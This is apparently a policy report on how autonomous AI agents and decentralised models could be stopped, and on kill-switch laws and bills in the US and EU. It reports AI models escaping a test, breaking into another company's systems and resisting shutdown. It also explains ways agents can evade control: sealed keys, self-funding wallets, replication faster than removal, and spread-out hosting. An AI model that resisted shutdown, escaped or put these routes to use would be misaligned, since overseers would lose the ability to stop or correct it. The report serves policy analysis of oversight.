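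However, the agent needs all of these layers at once. Suppose it needs *k* different things, and *m*ᵢ is the smallest number of parties who could together deprive it of the *i*-th. Then the number of parties needed to stop it is

min(*m*₁, *m*₂, …, *m*ₖ).

If an agent relies on one company's AI model, that company can stop it alone, even if it would take 34 validators to freeze the agent's money and 500 machine owners to deny it a computer. If the agent can switch among five model providers, all five have to refuse to serve it.

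Sealed hardware can also be breached. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the sealed areas of modern Intel and AMD server chips. The attacker needs physical access to the machine. An owner who knew that a harmful agent was on their computer might therefore be able to take the agent's keys and money, but a thief with access to the machine might be able to do the same.

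### What three agents still depend on

Truth Terminal is a chatbot created by Andy Ayrey, a performance artist and independent researcher (Walker, 2025, *An AI became a crypto millionaire*). It posted on the social network X, where it asked for and received $50,000 in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen. Its supporters launched a cryptocurrency, GOAT, which briefly reached a total value of $1 billion. Hu and Rong rate Truth Terminal's hardness as lower because X could have suspended its account at any time.

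They consider Spore.fun close to the maximum. Marvin Tong of Phala created the platform. Its AI agents keep their keys in sealed hardware, run on Phala's rented machines and use smart contracts on the Solana blockchain. Each agent raises money by issuing its own token, a tradable unit of cryptocurrency. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), an agent can produce two offspring once its tokens are worth $500,000 in total, and the token's holders vote on what the offspring will be like. Hu and Rong report that even the developers cannot end a running agent or read its keys.

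People still have some power over these agents. *Conversable Complexity* (2026) points out that pressures from markets and online attention determine which agents survive. If traders stop buying an agent's tokens, it may run out of money to pay for its machine. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that most agents of this type have a single source of income, usually a token, which leaves them exposed to changes in platforms' policies.

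Sigil Wen released Automaton in February 2026 as software for agents that earn the money to keep themselves running. In the project's description, Wen calls an automaton "sovereign" and writes, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reported that thousands of agents were already running and that they used up $1,000 server credits within minutes.

Automaton agents rent computers and AI models through Wen's own service, Conway Cloud. The cryptocurrency publication Bankless says the service takes payment in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies tied to the value of an ordinary currency, and requires no account or proof of identity. The models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. *Conway's "Autonomous AI" Experiment*, an article reposted on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, says that Conway's core system is closed source and that its server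 holds the access keys for the models. If so, Conway could stop any agent that had not moved elsewhere, and the three AI companies could do the same by cutting off Conway.

| What the agent needs | Who could withdraw it from Truth Terminal | Who could withdraw it from a Spore.fun agent | Who could withdraw it from an Automaton agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | Ayrey | The model's host, unless the agent runs its own copy | Conway, or the AI companies together |
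| Computer | Ayrey or the hosting company | The machine owners on Phala's network, together | Conway |
| Social media account | X | X | The platform, if the agent uses one |
| Money | Whoever holds the wallet's keys | Traders and exchanges | Customers, or the stablecoin's issuer |

Nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet at the level of the blockchain's rules, as Qu and colleagues write, but the companies that issue the two largest stablecoins, USDT and USDC, can freeze the coins at any address, and both have done so. An agent could instead keep its money in Bitcoin or ether, which no company can freeze in this way, but a fall in the price could then leave it unable to pay its bills.

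Having a wallet is a small step towards independence. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, point out that it lets an agent pay without human approval but does not stop anyone from shutting down its model or its servers. Qu and colleagues describe four levels of independence:

| Level | What the agent can do | How people can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out tasks using resources that a person supplies | End the program or revoke its credentials |
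| 2 | Earn enough to cover its own costs | Shut down the machine it runs on, however much money it has |
| 3 | Rent new machines and copy itself to them | Remove copies faster than it makes them |
| 4 | Change its methods and code when conditions change | As at level 3, but against an opponent that adapts |

Level 3 requires growth to be faster than removal, the same condition that decides whether a botnet survives. Level 2 requires expected income to at least equal the combined cost of the model, tools, computers, transaction fees and failed attempts. Qu and colleagues found little evidence in April 2026 that agents could meet this condition for long. They cited a test in which agents completed only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects, but that result dates from 2025 and agents have improved greatly since.

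Developers may also keep some control because they want the profits. Qu and colleagues expect early self-funding agents to share a wallet with their developer or pay the developer a share of their surplus. A developer who shares the wallet can cut off the agent's funds by emptying the wallet.

A sealed agent may still be open to persuasion. In an experiment called Freysa, an AI agent controlled a pot of money that people could win only by convincing it to hand the money over. Someone succeeded in November 2024 and won about $47,000. Investigators could try the same approach on a harmful agent, but they could not rely on it.

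### Blockchains that people have stopped or rewritten

A blockchain resists interference only while enough of its participants want it to. On many blockchains, validators deposit money, called stake, and a transaction needs approval from validators who hold more than two-thirds of the total stake. If 100 validators have equal stakes, 67 must approve each transaction, so any 34 can block one by refusing. The same arithmetic applies to key-holders who share the power to renew a lease.

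In 2016, Ethereum relied on miners, who competed to add transactions by performing calculations. That year, investors put about $150 million into The DAO, an investment fund that consisted of a smart contract. On 17 June, a thief exploited a flaw that let them withdraw money repeatedly before the contract updated its records. They took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million. Under the contract's rules, the thief could not move the money for several weeks, which gave others time to respond.

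On 20 July, 33 days after the theft, about 85% of miners switched to a version of Ethereum that moved the money to a new contract, from which investors could reclaim it. No fixed number of people had to agree, because each miner, exchange and user chose which version to run. In an informal vote beforehand, about 87% of the ether counted was in favour, but the vote covered only about 5% of all ether. Some people rejected the change and continued the old record as a separate blockchain, Ethereum Classic, on which the thief kept the money.

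The Ethereum community has refused to repeat this. In 2017 a bug locked up more than 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and proposals to release the money failed.

Newer blockchains have acted faster. On 22 May 2025, a thief took about $220 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Within hours, validators with more than a third of the stake were refusing transactions from the thief's addresses, which froze about $160 million. The thief had already moved the rest to Ethereum, where Sui's validators could not freeze it. A week after the theft, validators holding 90.9% of the stake had voted for an upgrade that transferred the frozen money without the thief's signature.

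On 27 December 2025, an attacker created counterfeit tokens on another blockchain, Flow, and moved about $3.9 million off it. Validators halted the whole network within about six hours. The Flow Foundation then proposed erasing all transactions from shortly before the attack onward, including legitimate ones. It dropped this plan after companies that move money between Flow and other blockchains objected that their records would no longer match.

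| Case | What participants did | Whose agreement it took | Time since the theft or attack began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum, 2016 | Moved the stolen money | No fixed number, but about 85% of miners switched | 33 days |
| Sui, 2025 | Froze the thief's addresses | Validators with more than a third of the stake | Hours |
| Sui, 2025 | Transferred the frozen money | Validators with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour | 7 days |
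| Flow, 2025 | Halted the network | Enough validators to prevent new transactions | About 6 hours |

Validators could use the same powers against an AI agent by freezing its money or blocking its contracts. But the agent's program runs on other computers and could continue until its prepaid computer time ran out. The agent could also keep money on several blockchains, as the Cetus thief did. Halting a whole blockchain would stop everyone else's payments too.

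Validators may also be less willing to act against an agent. In all three cases, the victims were users of the blockchain, and doing nothing might have damaged confidence in it. An agent that harms only outsiders gives validators less reason to intervene, and the fees it pays give them some reason not to. Smart contracts can keep running even when a government opposes them. Those of Tornado Cash, a service for hiding the source of payments, kept running after the United States imposed sanctions on it in 2022. Bitcoin would probably be the hardest to stop. Allen and colleagues note that it has had no major outage for well over a decade, whereas other blockchains have had repeated ones.

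### Training a model on many owners' machines

A company can stop an agent that depends on its AI model by cutting off the agent's access. This would not work if the model had no single owner or host. Several start-ups are working towards such models by training them on computers owned by many different people.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two arrangements that policymakers often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates computers at several sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way and could have stopped the run at any time. In decentralised training, many people contribute computers and no central organisation coordinates them.

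The main technical obstacle is connection speed, because computers that train a model together normally have to exchange results constantly. In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) compares about 100 megabytes a second over the ordinary internet with 200 gigabytes a second inside a data centre, which is 2,000 times faster. Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model on different data for a while before the sites combine their changes. Kryś and colleagues report that this often cuts communication by a factor of up to 500. The volunteers' computers that trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, synchronised only once every 38 minutes.

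These methods could also help someone hide a training run. Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Kryś and colleagues warn that a developer could divide a large run among several cloud companies, none of which would see enough of it to recognise it.

Combining copies works only if each site can hold the whole model. For larger models, the network has to split the model among machines, which requires more communication. The network also has to handle machines that leave without warning, run at different speeds or send false results. Long found in 2024 that researchers had solved most of these problems separately but no system had solved all of them together. According to Kryś and colleagues, no training network was fully decentralised by mid-2025.

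One of the largest decentralised runs so far produced Covenant-72B, which was completed in early 2026. It has 72 billion parameters and learned from about 1.1 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule estimates the number of calculations in training as six times the parameters times the tokens:

6 × (7.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³.

Outside estimates for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, are around 5 × 10²⁶, about a thousand times as many. Companies rarely publish such figures for the most advanced models of 2026, but the gap with those models is probably at least as large.

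Long argues that payment could close the gap. Bitcoin shows how much hardware people will supply when they are paid. Its miners used an average of about 17 gigawatts of power in 2022, roughly 70 times what the 350,000 AI chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024 would draw. But Bitcoin miners mostly use specialised chips that cannot train AI models, and AI companies' data centres have grown greatly since 2024. Kryś and colleagues expect the large companies to stay ahead, partly because they can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent.

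### The no-off problem

Long proposes paying contributors with a share in the finished model. Each participant would hold only part of the model, and nobody could assemble a complete copy for less than the cost of training it again. Users would have to go through the network. Long calls the main danger of this design the "no-off" problem, because the model keeps working as long as enough participants remain to hold all its parts.

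An invented example shows how many participants would have to leave. Suppose a model has 100 parts, and 20 machines hold a copy of each, for 2,000 machines in all. If each machine has a probability *p* of going offline, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy of every part survives is

(1 − *p*²⁰)¹⁰⁰.

| Chance that each machine goes offline | Chance that the model survives |
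|---|---|
| 50% | 99.99% |
| 80% | 31% |
| 90% | Less than 0.001% |

Removing half the machines at random therefore achieves almost nothing. But if defenders could find the 20 machines that held one particular part, they could disable the model by removing 1% of the network. This would work only if they acted before the network made new copies of that part and if nobody had an offline backup. In this respect, the design is easier to stop than an ordinary open-weight model, which survives as long as one complete copy exists.

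Participants would also have a financial reason to stay. If 1,000 owners shared $100,000 a day in fees equally, each would earn $100. If half of them quit because they were worried about the model, and demand did not change, the others would each earn $200. Long adds that newcomers would have to turn down the same income.

Long suggests that, as an emergency measure, outsiders could join a dangerous training run and deliberately contribute bad results. This might work if the network checks only a sample of contributions and discourages cheating by taking a deposit, which contributors lose if caught. With a $100 deposit and a one-in-ten chance of a check, each bad contribution would cost the saboteur an average of $10. A government could submit 100,000 of them for about $1 million plus the cost of computing.

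Sabotage would fail if the network could check everything with little computation. Long also cites a method that provably tolerates malicious participants if they make up no more than about 9% of the network, though it does not work when the model is split among machines. Bad training results also cannot stop a model that has already finished training.

Kryś and colleagues call the ability to halt a model's training or use "shutdownability". They argue that open-weight models have not destroyed it, because running them at scale takes expensive chips that are usually in data centres. A network that spread this work over many owners' machines would remove that point of control. This could happen well before decentralised training catches up with centralised training, because the network could run an open-weight model that a company had trained in the ordinary way.

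### Freedom from control and the loss of an off switch

Supporters of these systems fear what a company or state could do with sole control of advanced AI. Long gives the example of AI tutors. If most schools used tutors built on a few companies' models, those companies would influence what children believed about politics and economics, and parents could not see how the models had been trained. Countries too small to train their own models would depend on foreign ones. A jointly owned model would give them a say in decisions, although contributors with more computing power would have more influence.

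Kryś and colleagues see another possible benefit in letting people contribute private data, such as recordings from their cars, without handing it to a company. They take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, and suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it stays well behind the leading models and society develops good enough defences.

Long, who works for Pluralis, a company developing decentralised training, concludes that this approach would reduce the total risk from advanced AI, partly because public training data and methods would rule out hidden dangerous behaviour. Allen and colleagues reject this kind of reasoning because even complete knowledge of a model's training data does not reveal how the model will behave, and no generally effective method exists for finding behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in it. Openness would help people study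 a dangerous model but would not by itself let them stop it.

Wen makes a similar case for Automaton, arguing that building independent agents openly is safer than building them in secret. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* reported that Buterin, whose blockchain is part of the infrastructure for such agents, replied, "Bro, this is wrong." According to Bankless, he thinks Ethereum should provide guardrails for AI, not help it escape supervision. He also objected that an agent relying on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models was not sovereign.

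Developers can avoid dependence on one company without making their software unstoppable. Hu and Rong describe total resistance to intervention as a design choice, not a technical necessity, and ask whether other designs could allow narrow, legitimate interventions. *Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins and colleagues, 2024) proposes a global blockchain registry that would sort agents into four levels of risk. The proposal would ban agents at the highest level and require strict audits of those at the next. Like ERC-8004, the registry would miss agents that don't register.

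A lease on the agent's money would be harder to avoid. The smart contract could release one week's funds at a time, and only if five of nine independent key-holders approved. Any five key-holders could then stop the agent by refusing, but no single company or government could. This would work only if the agent had no other income, so the contract would also have to receive everything the agent earned.

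## Laws and bills that require a kill switch or safe stop

A developer can let a group of key-holders stop an agent by cutting off its money, but no law requires this. Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have tried to require some kind of off switch. Most of these laws and bills place the duty on a company that already controls the software, so they suit the systems that are easiest to stop.

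### A promise in Seoul and a veto in California

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, signed voluntary safety commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies did not promise to be able to halt a model that was already running, though some news reports called the commitments a kill switch. No authority can enforce them.

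California's legislature tried to impose a real duty that August with its *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), better known as SB 1047. The bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of computing to train. Before training began, the developer had to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown". A full shutdown meant stopping the training, the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies and versions that someone had trained further.

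The duty would have covered only models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that published its model's parameters would not have had to halt the copies on other people's machines. Anyone who did enough further training, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have counted as the developer of the new version and had the same duty for the copies they controlled.

The bill also applied to computing clusters that had fast enough connections and could theoretically perform 10²⁰ calculations a second. At that speed, a training run would reach the bill's threshold for a model, 10²⁶ calculations, in about 12 days. Cluster operators would have had to assess whether large customers intended to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down the machines those customers were using. The decentralised training run for Covenant-72B used about 4.8 × 10²³ calculations, roughly one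 two-hundredth of the threshold for a model.

SB 1047 gave developers control of the kill switch, although TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* describes the bill as an attempt to create kill switches that governments could use. A developer had to publish a safety plan that described when it would order a full shutdown. It also had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue a developer that broke the rules.

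Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it judged models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. He then asked a group of experts to help design other safeguards, according to TechRepublic's *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*. This led to SB 53, a 2025 law that mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risks. Unlike SB 1047, an earlier draft of SB 53 did not require developers to be able to shut a model down, according to a California State Assembly analysis. SB 53 has since inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies.

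### Stop functions in European law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run power and water supplies. Providers must design these systems so that a person can use a stop button or a similar procedure to bring them to a halt in a safe state. This is closer to a safe stop than to a kill switch. An organisation that uses such a system must appoint trained people to oversee it, and they can halt only their own organisation's installation.

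The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for most listed uses and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Another part of the Act lets the Commission order the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. For an open-weight model, such an order could end only the official distribution.

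The EU also requires a way to stop smart contracts. Under Article 36 of the Data Act, it must be possible to end or interrupt a contract's transactions so that it does not keep running by accident. The duty falls on the vendor of the application that uses the contract or, if there is no vendor, on whoever deploys the contract for others as a business. On a public blockchain, someone must hold the key that triggers the stop, so complying with Article 36 gives a program a controller it might otherwise lack. Blockchain companies objected to this while the law was a draft.

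The article covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to share data, so it does not cover a contract that pays an AI agent's server bills. It took effect on 12 September 2025. Two months later, the Commission proposed deleting it as part of a package to simplify digital rules. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must agree to the deletion.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

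The most detailed US proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill counts an AI system as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices.

A company is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It operates such a system, or another system that incorporates it.
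- It offers the technology to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year.

An organisation is exempt if it operates or offers the technology only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. The Department of Homeland Security would update the definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after. It would have to consider, among other things, the burden on small businesses and how developers release their models' parameters.

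In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says the bill targets the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. It would probably not cover ordinary businesses that use a product with ChatGPT inside it.

The revenue condition could exclude some of the newest models. If "such technology" means a single model, a model released in January would have no revenue from the previous year, however much it earned by December. A company that replaced its best model every few months might never have a covered model. The department could close this gap by counting revenue from all of a company's models.

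### What companies would have to be able to stop

The bill would require the department to make rules within 90 days. The rules would require a covered company to be able to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access to it, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down.

The department would also have to consider requiring a graduated set of responses, though it would not have to adopt one. The mildest response is to slow the model down or limit its computing power. Others are to disable one of its abilities, suspend it, shut it down, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving services could help with a safe stop, since a hospital could keep working with an older model. The department's voluntary standards for shutting a system down would be due after 180 days, three months later than the compulsory rules.

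The department could issue an emergency order once it determined that one of four kinds of incident had occurred outside structured testing:

- Someone or something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system does something that its developer or operator did not intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
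- A "loss-of-control scenario" occurs, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Examples of the last kind include changing safety restrictions without permission and gaining unauthorised access to the model's own parameters. Only the second kind requires a minimum level of harm, so the government could act on an early warning, such as a model concealing what it is doing, before anyone is hurt.

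### Orders, appeals and penalties

The Secretary of Homeland Security would act through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the incident's nature and immediacy. The company must preserve the model's parameters and records, notify users where feasible, and confirm that it has complied. The department must then verify compliance, for example by inspecting the site, and report to Congress.

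A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, but would have to obey it in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company would have 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review it. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no test for lifting it.

The bill would require companies to report an incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. This is slow for software that can do great damage in minutes, as Knight Capital's trading program did. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026) notes that OpenAI's rogue models operated unchecked on the internet for four days. A company that discovered such an escape on the first day could legally wait until 11 days after it ended to report it.

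Breaking the rules could cost a company up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the threshold of $500 million a year from the technology earns about $1.4 million a day from it, so it would have a strong reason to obey. A company that earned $36.5 billion a year, or $100 million a day, could lose more by shutting down than by paying the penalty. The attorney general's power to ask a court to enforce the order may be a greater threat to such a company.

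### A forced halt without a kill-switch law

On 12 June 2026, before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check the nationality of so many users, so the order became "a de facto global shutdown" of both models, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). The models returned on 1 July, according to an October 2026 Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

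The government did not publish the legal basis for its order, but Lawfare considered export law the most likely one. Under US export rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The department can immediately impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it a letter, without the public consultation that a new rule normally needs.

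The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models. It would have achieved much less against an open-weight model, partly because US export rules generally do not cover technology that is already public.

According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, Alan Rozenshtein concludes that the government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent rules for when to use it. Congressman Ted Lieu's office made a similar point in the press release for Lieu and Moran's bill, writing that the department had to "awkwardly use an export law" because the models were so capable at hacking.

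The press release presents the bill as an answer to both the Anthropic case and OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. But the emergency power probably would not have applied to either. The government was concerned about what Anthropic's models could do, and the emergency power requires an incident that has already happened. As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, the OpenAI break-in began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others.

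A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, or testing by simulated attack, as taking place in a controlled environment. That argument would not resolve the problem that the model was unreleased. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the break-in, which may explain why it fits the incident poorly.

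### Later proposals in Congress and California

Republican Senator John Kennedy proposed a simpler duty in his AI Emergency Button Act. Anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company would decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent to advance the bill, a procedure that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay. The bills before the Senate also included one from Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley. None of the three had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc's *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an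 AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (2026).

The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September, is meant to ensure that businesses and federal agencies can see and stop dangerous agents in their own networks. According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026), most organisations cannot reliably tell how many unauthorised agents they have, who built them or what they can access. An employee may have started such an agent, or a supplier may have hidden one inside other software.

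On 18 November, California Governor Newsom published recommendations from a state agency and four outside experts. Under the recommendations, companies would need verified shutdown procedures for their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI. The state could use its shutdown power when a company refused to contain a system itself, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). The deadline for reporting critical incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours.

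| Proposal or law | Who decides on a stop | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | Voluntary |
| SB 1047 (California) | The developer | Vetoed in 2024 |
| AI Act, Article 14 (EU) | The organisation using a high-risk system | Adopted in 2024; the Commission proposed a later start in 2025 |
| Data Act, Article 36 (EU) | The vendor or deployer of the smart contract | Took effect in September 2025; the Commission proposed deleting it that November |
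| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | The company, or Homeland Security after an incident | In a House committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | The company | Blocked from fast-track passage in September |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US) | The business or agency whose network the agent is in | Introduced in September |
| California's recommendations | The company, or the state if it refuses | No bill yet; legislators return on 7 December |

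Lieu wants Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before its term ends in early January, when unfinished bills lapse. If it doesn't, he will be better placed to try again, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-highest post there. In California, Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the legislature to put "real shutdown authority into law".

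Congress could also limit what California may do. Broadband Breakfast reports that the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Planned changes, described in a summary published on 19 November, would instead preserve state laws that protect people more than federal law does. Lieu opposes any federal law that sets a ceiling on state protections.

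### Who would receive the order

A duty to stop a system is useful only if it binds someone who can carry it out. The table applies three of the texts to four kinds of system, treating SB 1047 as if it had become law.

| System | AI Kill Switch Act | SB 1047 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced model on one company's servers | The company, if it earned enough from the technology | The developer | The user organisation, if the use is high-risk |
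| Open-weight model on many owners' machines | Large companies that host it, for their own services only | The developer, for its own copies only | Each organisation with a high-risk use, for its own copy |
| Agent in sealed hardware | The company hosting its AI model, if a covered company does | The model's developer, if it controls the copy the agent uses | Usually nobody |
| Network of agents from many firms | Each covered model company separately | Each developer separately | Each organisation with a high-risk use, separately |

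All three texts work for the hosted model. The company can also suspend just one account. If several cloud companies offer the same model, the department would have to send an order to each one that qualified.

The effect on the open-weight model depends largely on how the department interprets the duty to be able to "shut down such technology". If the duty covers only the company's own service, the other copies keep running. If it also covers those copies, it might effectively prohibit a covered company from publishing a powerful model, since the company could not shut them down. The department's instruction to consider how developers release their models' parameters allows either interpretation.

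The thresholds also exclude models that many people train or run together. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and rents for $2.50 an hour, repeating the training of Covenant-72B would take about 333,000 chip-hours and cost roughly $830,000, less than 1% of the bill's threshold. The 1,000 owners in the earlier example, who shared $100,000 a day in fees, would together earn $36.5 million a year, far below the $500 million threshold even if a court treated them as a single company.

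If a sealed agent relies on a hosted model, an order could require the host to suspend the agent's account, but the host would first have to identify the account. If the agent runs its own copy of an open-weight model, no order under any of the three texts would stop it, because the owner of the machine is not a covered company. Article 36 of the Data Act would help only if the agent depended on a smart contract for sharing data.

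The network of agents poses a different problem, because each order covers one company's technology and the harm may come from several companies' technologies combined. Suppose the agents run on 20 different models, and those on each model cause $6 million of damage. The total is $120 million, but no single system has reached the $100 million threshold. The department could still act if one of the models had also hidden its actions or pursued an unintended goal. If all the agents used the same model, one order could stop them, along with every other service built on that model.

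Contracts may cover parts of such a network sooner than legislation does. Bhargava says that some companies already ask their AI suppliers for shutdown rights, because a customer cannot itself shut down software that runs on someone else's servers. But a contract binds only the companies that sign it, so a business harmed by a stranger's agent would have no contractual right to have it shut down.

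### Who should hold the switch

Kennedy would leave the decision to stop a system to the company that runs it, which knows the system best and can act fastest. But the company loses money whenever it stops the system, and it may not want to admit that it has lost control, so the AI Kill Switch Act and California's recommendations let a government overrule it.

Government officials have their own interests and could abuse a kill-switch power. A president, for example, could use it to punish an AI company that refused to cooperate. Lawfare notes that earlier in 2026 the US government made a "legally dubious attempt" to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a single department would decide that an incident had occurred, issue the order and rule on the first appeal.

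Lieu argues that the government needs "clear authority and process" to shut down rogue models. The June order supports his argument, since the bill would require a defined incident, consultation, a report to Congress and a right of appeal. However, the bill would leave the government's export powers in place, so an official could avoid the new procedure by sending another letter. Congress could reduce the risk of abuse by making each emergency order lapse after a week unless the government persuaded a court to renew it.

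Critics also question when a kill switch would be required or used. Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The cost and revenue thresholds in Lieu's bill exclude most software of that kind, which partly answers the objection.

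The bill does not settle what counts as a loss of control. A shopping assistant that recommends expensive products because its training rewarded sales could be said to pursue an unintended goal, and the definition sets no minimum level of harm. It is also unclear whether the definition covers a criminal using a model as he intends but against the developer's wishes, because the bill refers to the intentions of the "developer or operator". The requirement that orders be proportionate should prevent a full shutdown in the shopping example, but the department decides what is proportionate.

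A shutdown could also harm people who depend on the system. *Washington Examiner's An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it (2026)*, an opinion article, puts this objection in its strongest form in its title. The bill's graduated measures are meant to limit this damage, and the department must consider the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rules. But an emergency order only has to be proportionate to the incident, and the bill doesn't separately require anyone to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself. SB 1047 was better in this respect because the developer's duty to consider such harm applied at the moment of shutdown. The effects can also spread beyond an order's target. In the Anthropic case, an order about foreigners cut off Americans too.

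Another danger is that attackers could use the switch. The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that compulsory switches would endanger critical infrastructure and weaken American leadership in AI. The Clipper Chip was a 1993 US government design that encrypted telephone calls but let the authorities obtain the keys. In 1994, a researcher found a way around the government's access. Few people bought the chip, and the project failed.

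The comparison is weak for hosted models, because the companies that run them can already turn them off, so a legal duty would give attackers little new to exploit. It is much stronger for downloaded models and sealed hardware, where a switch would need a remote channel into other people's machines. Anyone who took control of that channel could halt them all.

Supporters deny that control slows the industry down. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, argues in the bill's press release that developers who can stop their agents will win more customers. The contract terms that Bhargava describes are some evidence for this, though she also expects the capability to be expensive to build, especially for existing systems. The sponsors cite a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring such a capability, but that support does not show whom voters would trust to use it.

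Even a well-designed order works only if the company can carry it out. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the government would need private companies to cooperate, and that models might one day be able to bypass the switch. TechRound cites a study in which seven advanced models acted to avoid being shut down. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies to place the switch where the model cannot alter it, or to test it regularly, although the department could add both requirements in its rules. California's recommendations would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut them down. A demonstration could expose a broken switch before an emergency. A drill might have exposed the problem with OpenAI's automatic shutdown before it failed in September.

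## Who can be held to the rules when there is no operator

A company can be ordered to show that its shutdown procedure works, but nobody can do this for a program that runs on a public blockchain without an operator. Still, people write such programs, put them online, maintain the machines they run on and pay to use them. Courts have begun to decide what these people can be legally required to do.

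*Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (Hu and Rong, 2026) distinguishes two reasons an order to stop a program with no central controller can fail. In an accountability gap, the authorities cannot identify anyone to receive the order. In an incapacitation gap, they know who is responsible, but that person cannot change the running program.

### The people a rule can still reach

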